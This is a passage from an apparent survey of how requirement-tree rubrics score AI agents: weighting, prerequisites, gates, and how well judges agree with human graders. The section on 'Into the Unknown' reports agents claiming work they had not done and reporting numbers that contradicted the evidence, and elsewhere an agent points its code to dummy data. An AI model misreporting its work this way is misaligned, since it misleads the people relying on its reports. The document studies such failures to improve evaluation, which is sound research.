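Leaving a requirement out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and can matter as much as any of the schemes in the table. Wang and colleagues rescored the reports using only the questions addressed by a single expert report, the one from which they had derived the task. The agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and tau fell to 0.60. When they dropped the same number of questions at random, scores rose by only 1.2 points and tau was 0.81. For a team that bases its tree on one expert's view, missing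 requirements may therefore be a bigger problem than the choice of weights.

In other cases, the weights hardly matter. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management consulting tasks, with former consultants as graders. Half of the score came from the share of yes-or-no checks passed, about 15 per task, and half from an expert's marks for five broader qualities such as analytical rigour. The researchers then tried four other weightings, which lowered the weight of the checks from 50% to between about 20% and 40%.

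Changing the weights moved no agent's average by as much as 1.5 points. OpenAI's o3-deep-research stayed between 60.8 and 62.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 52 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 39. Its score varied little because it passed about 60% of the checks and earned 63% of the available marks, and any weighted average of the two lies between them. A separate rule sets a response's score to zero if any of the five marks is zero. That rule had a much larger effect, lowering Claude's average by nearly 12 points.

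This stability is partly because the test changed only the balance between two broad measures of the same response. The test doesn't show what would happen if the weights of individual checks changed, or if the two measures covered more distinct skills, as code and results do in PaperBench.

Qian and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a tree and a flat list. They changed only how the leaf verdicts were combined, then measured how often the answer that people preferred got the better score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the flat list was right 73.2% of the time and the tree 72.6%. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3%. A more elaborate weighting scheme never improved the accuracy of either structure by more than 0.3 percentage points.

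A tree's weights can still matter despite this result. The flat list was weighted too, by a model's rating of each leaf's importance from 1 to 5. The test also involved choosing between two answers to the same request, where only the order of the scores matters. If a change of weights lowers both scores by 20 points, the choice stays the same. But someone who reads that an agent replicated 44% of a paper will draw a different conclusion about what the agent can do than someone who reads 67%.

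Yang and colleagues found more support for careful weighting. On six similar benchmarks, their pairwise method chose the preferred answer more often than either equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Qian and colleagues never tested equal weights. Weighting criteria at least roughly by importance probably helps, especially when a list mixes essential and trivial ones. There is weaker evidence that a sophisticated scheme does much better than a simple one, and neither study used long pieces of agent work.

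Testing a benchmark's weights takes almost no work because it doesn't require new verdicts. A researcher can recalculate the scores under several plausible weightings and report which parts of the ranking stay the same. Publishing the score for each branch is even more useful, since readers with different priorities can then apply their own weights.

### Failing one essential requirement

Some requirements are essential, meaning the rest of the work is of little use without them. Aich and colleagues propose failure score retention as a measure of how well a rubric's weights reflect this. It is the largest share of the score that an agent can keep after failing exactly one essential requirement and meeting all the others. If all the weights are positive, it equals 1 minus the smallest effective weight of any essential requirement.

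In the small tree above, an agent that fails one of the two results leaves and meets every other requirement scores 75%. If only the results leaves are essential, failure score retention is 75%. If the execution leaves are also essential, it rises to 96.9%, because failing one of them lowers the score by only 3.1 percentage points. The measure therefore depends on which leaves count as essential. Aich and colleagues leave that decision to their panel of GPT-5.5 personas, but a tree's author could mark the essential leaves while writing it.

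In MBABench-2.0, accuracy has the largest weight of the 12 categories, and more than half of that weight goes to the criterion that all the final calculations are correct. This is the most heavily weighted criterion, but it makes up only 10.36% of the score when every criterion applies to the task. A spreadsheet with a wrong answer can therefore still score almost 90%.

Higher weights can only partly prevent an agent from scoring well after failing an essential requirement, because the effective weights must add up to 1. If a tree has five essential leaves, at least one has a weight of 20% or less, even if all the other leaves in the tree have zero weight. An agent can fail that leaf and still score at least 80%. With 50 essential leaves, it can score at least 98%. Raising the weight of one essential leaf also lowers the weight of the others, so averaging can't make each of several failures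 decisive.

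## Prerequisites and must-pass requirements

In a weighted average, a leaf adds the same amount to the score whatever happens on the other leaves. This is a problem when one requirement has no value without another. For example, one DevAI task asks for a system that forecasts sales from a named dataset of store records. Its seven requirements are to load the data, split it into training and test sets, train a model, plot the forecast, plot it against the real figures, put the plots in a report, and make the report interactive. An agent that can't download the dataset might invent some sales figures and do the rest properly. It would then meet six of the seven requirements and score 86%, even though its forecast would be based on invented data. This is plausible, since one of DevAI's human graders noted that GPT-Pilot often pointed its code to dummy data.

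A fatal fault causes a similar problem. For example, the financial model with wrong final figures still scores almost 90%. Benchmark designers can override the average in such cases with prerequisites, as in DevAI, or with gates, which remove the credit for a branch or the whole task when the agent fails one requirement.

PaperBench has only two must-pass requirements, which it applies outside the averaging. The agent must supply `reproduce.sh` and must not use forbidden code. No rule within the tree makes a result leaf depend on the code that should have produced the result, so an agent can still earn credit for made-up numbers. If each result leaf listed the code and execution leaves for the same experiment as prerequisites, the scoring program could withdraw that credit if any of them failed, without any change to the judge.

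### Three scores from the same verdicts

Zhuge and colleagues scored the human verdicts on DevAI in three ways. The graders ignored prerequisites when judging each requirement, so the dependencies affect only the scoring. Where an earlier step had failed, one grader assumed that a minimal working version of it existed.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, each counted on its own | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
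| Requirements met, with prerequisites | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 0% | 1.81% | 1.81% |

When a requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lose about a third of their credit and MetaGPT loses 70%. MetaGPT probably loses so much because it saved little code, averaging 0.42 code files per task out of 4.42 files. Many DevAI requirements name the source file that must contain the code, so a plot can exist while the code it depends on is missing from the required file. Part of MetaGPT's loss may therefore come from how it saved files rather than from work it didn't do. The rule also shrinks GPT-Pilot's lead over second-place OpenHands from 1.9 points to 0.3.

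In the speech-emotion task, failing one requirement can affect how others are graded. Suppose the agent leaves out noise removal, so it fails the preprocessing requirement but meets the other six.

| | Requirement | Met on its own | Blocked by | Earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Load the dataset | yes | | yes |
| R1 | Preprocess the audio | no | | no |
| R2 | Extract acoustic features | yes | R1 | no |
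| R3 | Implement the model | yes | | yes |
| R4 | Save the recognition accuracy | yes | R2 | no |
| R5 | Save a confusion matrix | yes | R2, R4 | no |
| R6 | Let users upload recordings | yes | R2 | no |

The agent scores 6/7 (86%) when each requirement counts on its own and 2/7 (29%) when prerequisites are enforced. The lower score assumes that a blocked requirement also blocks those that depend on it. If the program checked only the verdicts on direct prerequisites, R2 would still lose its credit, but R4, R5 and R6 would keep theirs because the agent did extract the features, and the score would be 5/7. Anyone who publishes a score with prerequisites should specify which rule they used.

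A score of 2/7 seems too harsh here. A program can extract features from noisy audio, and users could still upload recordings and receive results. Zhuge and colleagues based the dependencies on a general seven-step process for developing AI systems, in which preprocessing comes before feature extraction. But a step can still be useful without the one that usually comes before it. In the sales task, by contrast, the dependencies produce a fair score. Every other requirement depends directly or indirectly on loading the dataset, so the agent that used invented figures scores zero.

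A tree's author can test each link by imagining that the agent fails the earlier requirement and meets the later one. If someone would still want the later work, the link shouldn't be there. Splitting the faulty preprocessing requirement into smaller leaves, as suggested earlier, doesn't by itself remove an unnecessary link, because the feature extraction requirement could still depend on all of them.

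### Critical and sequential requirements in Mind2Web 2

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, builds must-pass requirements into the trees themselves. Its 130 tasks require long web searches, and the trees cover both whether the agent's answer is correct and whether its cited sources support it. The trees average 50 requirements, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603.

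Every requirement is either critical or non-critical. A leaf scores 0 or 1. A requirement v with critical children K(v) and non-critical children N(v) gets its score s(v) from three rules:

- If any child in K(v) scores below 1, s(v) = 0.
- If every child in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) isn't empty, s(v) is the sum of the scores in N(v) divided by the number of children in N(v).
- If all the children are critical and all score 1, s(v) = 1.

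The average is unweighted, and it excludes critical children when there are non-critical ones. In that case, meeting a critical requirement only allows the other children to earn credit. A critical child also needs a perfect score, so if it is a branch that scores 0.9, its parent scores 0.

One of the benchmark's tasks is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the five items are non-critical, so the agent can earn partial credit for the items. Suppose each item has four critical checks, such as its size and whether the linked page confirms its price. The table compares the benchmark's rule with a plain average at every level.

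| Agent's answer | Mind2Web 2 rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget, four items right, the wardrobe fails one check | 80% | 95.8% |
| The same items, but over budget | 0% | 79.2% |
| Within budget, but every item fails one check | 0% | 79.2% |
| No items at all, so the total cost is zero | 0% | 16.7% |

The last row shows why critical requirements earn no credit of their own. An agent can stay within any budget by buying nothing, and a plain average would reward it for that. MBABench-2.0 has this problem, since an agent can score around 50% by returning the original spreadsheet unchanged. If the benchmark marked the requirements that the original file already meets as critical, an agent would earn no credit for meeting them but would still be penalised for breaking them.

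The second row is more debatable. An answer one dollar over budget scores zero, the same as an empty answer, although the user could swap one item for a cheaper one. A strict limit justifies the gate, but if the user would accept a small overrun, the budget should be an ordinary requirement.

A parent can also be sequential, which means that the judge checks its children in order and skips the rest after the first failure. For example, a task might ask for a certain paper and then for the email address of its first author. If the agent found the wrong paper, there is no point in checking the address. Otherwise, a parent's children are parallel, and the judge checks each of them regardless of how the others turn out. Suppose a parent has three non-critical children and the agent fails only the second. The parent scores 2/3 if the children are parallel, but 1/3 if they are sequential, because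 the skipped child counts as zero.

A chain is easier to write than DevAI's graph but can express less. If the seven speech requirements formed one chain, the failure on preprocessing would also block the model requirement, which doesn't depend on preprocessing, and the agent would score 1/7. *Mind2Web 2* describes its sequential rule as sufficient for its own tasks and leaves other kinds of logic to future work.

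For each agent, the benchmark reports partial completion, which is the average root score across tasks, and success rate, which is the share of tasks with a root score of 1. Because of the gates, even partial completion is stricter than a plain average of the same verdicts.

### Requiring every leaf to pass

*Into the Unknown*, in which agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, has a much stricter rule. A submission is valid only if it passes every leaf under three conditions: integrity, completeness, and sufficiency. Integrity covers whether the work is honest and its claims can be checked, completeness covers the required files and records, and sufficiency covers the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. Lee and colleagues also report a softer version, in which a submission meets a condition by passing at least 90% of its leaves.

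None of the 135 submissions was valid. Failing the integrity requirement was enough to rule out 114 of them, only one was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. A submission could have more than one of these integrity failures.

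The table gives the integrity results for the nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups.

| Agent | Integrity leaves passed | Submissions passing all of them | Submissions passing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Six other agents | 54.4–66.5% | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed more leaves than GPT-5.6-Sol but produced fewer submissions without an integrity failure, so its failures must have been spread over more papers. This evidence favors GPT-5.6-Sol for someone who cares how often an agent's paper can be trusted, although a difference of two submissions out of 15 could easily be chance.

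Every agent scored zero under the strict rule, so the main result doesn't distinguish between them. Yet GPT-6-Astra passed 83.6% of the leaves about the research itself, while GLM-5.3 passed 44.3%. The rule also gives the same result for very different failures. Inadequate files or records, such as a missing log or plan, affected 128 submissions. The scientific targets were missed in 83 submissions, and the other 52 weren't marked down on the targets but failed on other requirements.

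All-must-pass rules can also fail a correct submission because of a single mistake by the judge. Suppose a submission meets all 30 leaves in a tree, and the judge wrongly fails each leaf with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The submission then has a 0.98³⁰, or 55%, chance of passing every leaf. With 416 leaves, the PaperBench average, a perfect submission would pass about once in 4,500 attempts. For a perfect submission to pass all 30 leaves 95% of the time, the judge could wrongly fail only about one leaf in 600.

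The 90% rule allows three failures out of 30, so the perfect submission passes 99.7% of the time. But judge errors still matter near the threshold. A submission that really fails three leaves passes only if the judge makes no mistakes on the other 27, which happens about 58% of the time (assuming that the judge never passes a leaf by mistake). The rule also treats all leaves as interchangeable, so a paper whose only failure is an invented result passes as easily as one whose only failure is a trivial omission, which makes the rule a poor way to judge integrity.

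Judging error is unlikely to explain why no submission to *Into the Unknown* was valid. Even the best agent failed about one in six of the research leaves, far more than a 2% error rate would produce. Judging error matters more for near misses. Two GPT-6-Astra submissions passed at least 90% of the integrity leaves but not all of them, and one or two wrong verdicts could have decided the outcome. Lee and colleagues had the judge grade every submission four times, and a leaf passed only if the judge passed it at least three times. In the example with 30 leaves, this would raise the perfect submission's chance of passing from 55% to about 93% if the errors in the four runs were independent. Repeated runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

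Any gate makes a wrong verdict more damaging. In a plain average of 30 leaves, one wrong verdict changes the score by 3.3 points, but on a critical leaf it can reduce the whole score to zero. Critical leaves are therefore worth judging more carefully than the rest, for example by using an agent judge or having a person check every failure.

### Blocked leaves and unjudged leaves

A leaf may have no verdict because an earlier failure made it pointless to check, or because the judge itself failed. These cases need different treatment, and *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that are a useful model. Agents in this benchmark build 30 business applications, such as an online shop or a help desk, from requirements documents that average 4,363 lines. The benchmark has 5,370 checks, with 6,167 prerequisite links between them. Most checks are automatic tests of the running application,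 and a language model judges only what a test can't settle, such as whether a page's layout is reasonable.

If the agent hasn't passed a check's prerequisites, the program skips the check and gives it zero points. The check's points still count in the total available, so an agent can't raise its score by failing early. Suppose an application has 100 checks worth one point each, and the agent passes three and then fails a fourth on which the other 96 depend. It scores 3%. If the total left out the blocked checks, the agent would score 3 out of 4, or 75%, even though the application barely starts.

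When the language-model judge is switched off or its service fails, the program leaves the unjudged checks out of both the points earned and the points available. An agent that earns 45 of 90 judged points scores 50%, even if ten more points went unjudged. This is fairer than counting a technical fault against the agent, but it assumes the agent would have done about as well on the missing checks. That is doubtful in SaaSBench, where the language model judges things like layout and code organisation, and agents scored lowest on engineering quality. Dropping these checks would probably raise the score. The program logs how many points it drops, so readers can see how much of the score is missing.

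Dropping an unjudged leaf is riskier when other leaves depend on it. SaaSBench requires a prerequisite to have passed, so if one is left unjudged, a literal reading of the rule would block every check that depends on it and give the agent zeros for a fault in the judge. A gate has the opposite problem, because if an unjudged critical leaf is dropped, the submission can pass the gate without that check. In both cases, the program should retry the judgment and, if that fails, report the task as ungraded.

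An unjudged leaf also needs a different label from a requirement that doesn't apply and from one the judge couldn't decide from the available evidence. Insufficient evidence may be the agent's fault, for example if the task required it to keep a log and it didn't.

SaaSBench's prerequisites are more lenient than Mind2Web 2's gates in that any score above zero counts as a pass. Some checks give partial credit for a process with several steps, so a prerequisite can pass even if some of those steps fail. For example, if a customer database can add records but not delete them, the checks that depend on it could still run. This is reasonable when the later checks need only part of the earlier feature, and it prevents a minor fault from blocking a large part of the tree.

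A blocked check is skipped but lowers the score as much as a failed one, so a basic error still counts against the agent repeatedly. Ren and colleagues say that skipping prevents this, but that is true only of the diagnosis, since the results separate the check that failed from the ones it blocked. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored only 20.7%. The researchers examined 480 parts of the applications built by two agents and found that 63.5% belonged to software that never ran stably, and another 32.1% to software that opened but was structurally incomplete. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the agents couldn't deliver a working application, but much weaker evidence about whether they could write the billing or booking logic inside one.

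### Putting the rules in a program

Rubrics often state their gates in ordinary language, for example that an unsafe answer can't score above 2. If the judge gives one overall score, it has to apply this rule itself at the right point. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) moves such rules into a program. Before the judge receives any answer, a language model turns the rubric into a fixed graph. Some nodes are criteria for the judge to assess. Others are operations that convert a judgment into another form, combine several judgments, or apply a gate.

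A gate in this system can cap a score, mask it or veto it. The cap is a useful addition to the all-or-nothing rules above. In one example, the program combines the scores for factual accuracy and completeness, then caps the result if the judge has raised a safety flag. In the furniture task, a cap could limit an answer slightly over budget to 50%, say, instead of giving it nothing.

The researchers tested the graphs on four datasets of written answers with reference scores from 1 to 5. They scored the same judgments with a flat weighted rule and with the graph. The table shows how often each method matched the reference score exactly.

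| Dataset | Weighted rule | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26% | 50.05% |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.49% | 43.75% |
| BiGGen | 41.91% | 44.51% |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.96% | 33.32% |

The gain on SummEval is smaller than the normal variation between runs. On HelpSteer2 and BiGGen, the weighted rule was more often within one point of the reference score. The graph method also includes its own rule for converting the result to the five-point scale, so the gates may not have caused the improvement. None of the datasets contains long agent work, where prerequisites probably matter more than in a written answer.

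The stronger argument for a program is that it applies the same rule every time and records how it reached the score. But the rule can still be wrong, because the software accepts the first graph that has no loops and whose parts fit together, and no person checks whether it matches the meaning of the rubric. A model that misreads "should" as "must" could turn a minor preference into a requirement that fails every answer that doesn't meet it. Someone should read the gates before using a requirement tree to grade many submissions.

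### Matching the rule to the purpose

The best rule depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score.

| Purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Track the progress of agents that are far from finishing the task | Weighted average, with a score for each branch |
| Measure how much of the work rests on sound earlier steps | Prerequisites, with failed and blocked leaves reported separately |
| Compare answers that must respect a firm limit | A gate on that limit and an average of the rest |
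| Decide whether to use a submission without further work | Every essential leaf must pass, with a person checking the decisive verdicts |

A 90% threshold is useful for checking whether a strict rule is failing submissions over one or two doubtful verdicts, which is how *Into the Unknown* uses it. It doesn't serve any of the purposes above especially well. When some leaves are essential, it is better to mark them as critical and let the agent miss some of the others.

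A benchmark can compute all of these scores from the same verdicts, as DevAI did, if the judge grades every leaf, including those that a prerequisite has blocked. Skipping blocked leaves saves money, and in SaaSBench there may be nothing to test if the application won't start. But if the judge skips them, nobody can later calculate what the agent would have scored without the prerequisites or tell whether a badly chosen prerequisite caused most of its lost points.

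## Measuring agreement with human graders

No rule for combining verdicts can make up for wrong ones, so researchers compare the judge's verdicts with those of human graders. They usually publish the agreement as a single number, such as an F1 of 0.83 or an alignment rate of 90%. Whether that number is good depends on how many requirements the agent met, how the researchers averaged the results, and how reliable the human verdicts are.

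### The measures on one small table

Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 leaves:

| | Human: met | Human: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five measures are in common use:

- **Alignment rate**, also called accuracy or agreement, is the share of leaves on which the verdicts are the same: (12 + 76)/100, or 88%.
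- **Precision** is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the human shares: 12/16, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of the leaves the human marked as met that the judge also marked as met: 12/20, or 60%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/(0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. It ignores the 76 leaves that both graders marked as not met.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement beyond chance. The human passes 20% of the leaves and the judge 16%. If they chose independently at those rates, both would say "met" on 3.2% of leaves and both would say "not met" on 67.2%, so they would agree on 70.4%. Kappa is (88 − 70.4)/(100 − 70.4), or 0.59.

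An alignment rate of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge could reach 80% by marking every leaf as not met without opening a file. That judge's kappa and recall would both be 0.

Suppose the same judge grades a stronger agent, which meets 60 of 100 leaves. The judge still passes 60% of the met leaves and wrongly passes 5% of the unmet ones.

| | 20% of leaves met | 60% of leaves met |
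|---|---|---|
| Alignment rate | 88% | 74% |
| Precision | 75% | 95% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Alignment rate of the best constant verdict | 80% | 60% |

The judge is no better or worse than before, but its alignment rate has fallen by 14 points and its F1 has risen. Readers need to know the share of leaves met to compare such figures between studies. A judge can also get a high F1 without evaluating anything. In the second column, marking every leaf as met gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.75, which is slightly higher than the judge's F1.

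Some researchers prevent this by macro-averaging, which here means calculating F1 separately for the "met" and "not met" verdicts and taking the mean, so that both groups have equal weight. In the first table, F1 is 0.67 for "met" and 0.93 for "not met", which gives a mean of 0.80. A paper could therefore report an F1 of either 0.67 or 0.80 for the same 100 verdicts.

### JudgeEval: five papers graded by hand

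Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge, PaperBench's fixed-prompt judge, on JudgeEval, a separate benchmark of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications were written from scratch, and others were modified versions of the papers' original code. The team graded every leaf by hand and compared five models' verdicts with the human ones.

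| Judge | Cost per paper | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | $0 | 0.49 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 | 63% |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 83% |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 74% |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 84% |

o3-mini was the clear choice for the main experiments because it scored within 0.01 of o1 at less than a tenth of the price, and was cheaper and better than GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table gives little indication of how well a current judge could do.

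The F1 is an average over the five papers, equally weighted. Starace and colleagues don't specify whether the F1 within a paper covers only the "met" verdicts or averages over both kinds. Under either method, the random judge's score of 0.49 means the replications probably contained a fairly even mix of met and unmet leaves. If F1 covers only "met" verdicts, a coin flip scores 0.49 when just under half of the leaves are met. If it averages over both kinds, a coin flip scores about 0.49 when the share of met leaves is anywhere between roughly a third and two-thirds.

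The submissions that SimpleJudge graded in the benchmark were much weaker than those in JudgeEval, and the best agent in the main experiment scored 21%. If a judge is right about 83% of the met leaves and 83% of the unmet ones, its precision is 83% when half the leaves are met. When only a fifth are met, its precision falls to 55%, so almost half of the leaves it passes should have failed. An F1 score from JudgeEval therefore doesn't carry over to weak submissions, even if the judge's accuracy on met and unmet leaves stays the same.

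Agreement also varied with the type of leaf:

| Judge | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Result match leaves were the easiest for every model, probably because a missing or clearly different number is often enough to decide the grade. To grade a code leaf, the judge may have to follow the logic through several files and decide whether an unfamiliar implementation is equivalent to the paper's method. Starace and colleagues consider a score of 0.72 on code leaves acceptable for tracking progress.

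However, code leaves hold more than half of the weight in PaperBench by the earlier estimate, while result match leaves make up only 7% of the leaves. The judge is therefore least reliable on the leaves that contribute most to a typical score. The cheaper PaperBench Code-Dev variant grades only code leaves.

JudgeEval doesn't measure how well two human graders agree. Starace and colleagues treat the human verdicts as correct, and their chart of cost and performance shows the human expert as ideal. They say the judge is less accurate than an expert, but an F1 of 0.83 doesn't measure how much less. If a second expert disagreed with the first on one code leaf in ten, some of the judge's apparent errors would be matters of opinion or the first expert's mistakes.

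The replications also differ from ordinary agent work because agents are not allowed to use the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges on submissions designed to mislead them, which JudgeEval doesn't do.

### DevAI: two judges and three people

In the DevAI study, three graders each marked all 365 requirements for the three agent systems, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Zhuge and colleagues measured both the graders and the judges against this consensus. The table shows alignment rates in per cent. The plain judge is a language model without the agent judge's modules for finding evidence. The first row follows from the share of requirements that the consensus marked as met.

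| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not met" | 77.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Plain judge, files only | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent judge, files only | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Plain judge, files and trajectory | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Agent judge, files and trajectory | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| Human grader 38bb | 92.6 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| Human grader 231a | 92.1 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
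| Human grader cn9o | 83.3 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of the three people | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Majority vote of the three people | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The plain judge's best result, 84.2% on MetaGPT, is only six percentage points better than answering "not met" every time. On OpenHands, its lead is three points. Zhuge and colleagues warn that alignment rates can mislead because unmet requirements are so common.

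The published percentages are enough to calculate the other measures. These are the results for the judges that saw only the files:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge: precision | 66% | 90% | 64% |
| Plain judge: recall | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Plain judge: kappa | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Agent judge: precision | 71% | 77% | 89% |
| Agent judge: recall | 81% | 91% | 89% |
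| Agent judge: kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The plain judge showed moderate skill on MetaGPT and very little on OpenHands, where it marked five out of six met requirements as unmet. Its alignment rate still looked passable because most of the requirements it marked as unmet really were unmet. The agent judge's advantage was much clearer in kappa than in alignment, especially on OpenHands. However, the agent judge was too lenient toward GPT-Pilot, where almost a quarter of the requirements it passed were unmet according to the consensus.

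Zhuge and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that both judges did better with the trajectory. On MetaGPT, the trajectory lowered the plain judge's alignment rate by 15 points and its kappa from 0.52 to 0.18, so the plain judge did worse than a judge that always answers "not met". The text also gives the agent judge's alignment rate on OpenHands with the trajectory as 92.07%, but the table has 90.16%. The table is almost certainly right, because the test of individual modules also gives 90.16%, and 92.07% is the figure for MetaGPT.

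Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge could be more useful than an average human grader working alone. It beat the human average on all three systems when given the trajectory, but only on OpenHands when given just the files. One grader did much worse than the other two, which lowered that average. On GPT-Pilot, the agent judge trailed both of the better graders in either setting, and on OpenHands it led the best grader by only one or two requirements.

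The researchers chose the judge's modules using the verdicts on OpenHands, which favours the judge in the comparison on that agent. But each human grader helped form the consensus, so each is partly being compared with their own opinions, which favours the humans. Comparing the judge with a fourth person who took no part in the discussion would have been fairer.

### How far the people agreed

Before discussing their judgments, pairs of DevAI graders disagreed on 10% to 30% of requirements. All three graders were AI experts who co-wrote the study. They had discussed basic standards before grading but had few written instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the bias of ordinary human grading.

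The graders described using different methods, which explains some of their disagreement. Grader 38bb required code to run and perform the function, and chose a starting point for the program if the agent hadn't supplied one. Grader cn9o judged the code by eye without running it. This grader was lenient about vague requirements but rejected results with no clear source code behind them. Grader 231a didn't think it necessary to run the code either, and accepted imperfect plots if they made sense. More detailed instructions could have prevented some of these differences.

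The graders' speed may also have been a factor. In the first round, they spent 58 hours on 3,285 verdicts, or just over a minute per verdict, including the time to look through the project. The discussion took another 28.5 hours of their time, for a total of 86.5 hours.

The majority vote matched the consensus on 94% to 95% of requirements. In about one case in 18, the graders overturned the majority vote after discussion, perhaps because one grader noticed an error that the other two missed. A team with a small budget could use the majority vote and save a third of the hours, but its labels would include these errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would appear to be right only 95% of the time.

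Caldwell and colleagues, by contrast, report that similarly skilled experts never disagreed when grading the same penetration test for PentestJudge, so they give no error rate for the human verdicts. Such complete agreement is possible, since many of their requirements are narrow factual statements about a log, such as whether the agent touched a particular account. But they don't say how many leaves two people graded. If it was 30, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10% even though they saw no disagreements.

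Perfect agreement among the experts is weak evidence that the requirements are clear, because the experts had helped write them and shared an understanding that another tester might not have. For example, one requirement told the agent not to brute-force credentials, by which the experts meant trying passwords against a live login. Some of the judges also counted cracking stolen password hashes as brute-forcing and failed the agent, a reading that the wording allowed.

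PentestJudge's best F1, 0.83 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matches o3-mini's on JudgeEval only by coincidence, because the tasks, the mix of met and unmet leaves and perhaps the averaging method differ. The PentestJudge figure also comes from only three trajectories. Each model graded them five times, which measures how consistent the judge is but not how well it would grade other penetration tests.

The overall F1 also conceals large differences between the categories of leaf:

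| Judge | Overall | Operational objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first overall because operational objectives make up most of the tree. GPT-4.1 looks like the better judge of whether the agent worked discreetly. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using different models for different categories, which is sensible, but three trajectories are too few to establish which model is best for each. The extreme figures may be based on only a few leaves.

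Caldwell and colleagues also describe Kimi K2's F1 of 0.79 as "79% agreement with human judges", but the rate of agreement is the model's accuracy, which was 81%. The difference between F1 and accuracy is small here, but the earlier example shows it can be much larger.

### Checks from 2026

More recent benchmarks report closer agreement. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 842 tasks based on "skills", written procedures for particular kinds of work. Some requirements concern the finished files and others the process. The judge was GPT-5.5, working as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software.

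Li and colleagues checked the judge by comparing two of its runs with human verdicts on 941 decisions across 50 tasks. Both runs matched the human verdict about 96% of the time, with kappas of 0.901 and 0.905. The two runs disagreed with each other almost as often as either disagreed with the human.

This is the strongest result among these studies, and the sample is large enough to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the first run's kappa is 0.86 to 0.94. If the human and the judge passed similar shares of the requirements, the alignment and kappa imply that about three-quarters were met. A judge that passed everything would then have agreed with the human on about 76% of decisions, well below this judge's 96%.

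However, all the decisions concern work by Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the benchmark. A weaker agent may leave more half-finished work, which is harder to grade. The account of the check also omits the number of human graders and whether they had already seen the judge's verdicts. A grader who sees a verdict and its explanation first may be inclined to accept it.

The close agreement with human graders depends on using GPT-5.5 as the judge, not just on the requirements. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same work, it found that the finished files met all their requirements in 30% of the tasks for which the agent had the written procedure. Human graders found this in 54% of those tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 52% in one run and 56% in the other. Li and colleagues emphasise that both judges ranked the three agents in the same order. But a team that validated GPT-5.5 and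 then switched to Sonnet 5.5 would be using a much stricter judge without evidence that it agreed with people.

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller check. Its agents handle insurance approvals, appeals and equipment orders in simulated hospital and insurer systems. The 135 tasks have 1,698 requirements. Ordinary programs test 1,177 of them against the final state of the systems, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which concern free text such as an argument for an appeal.

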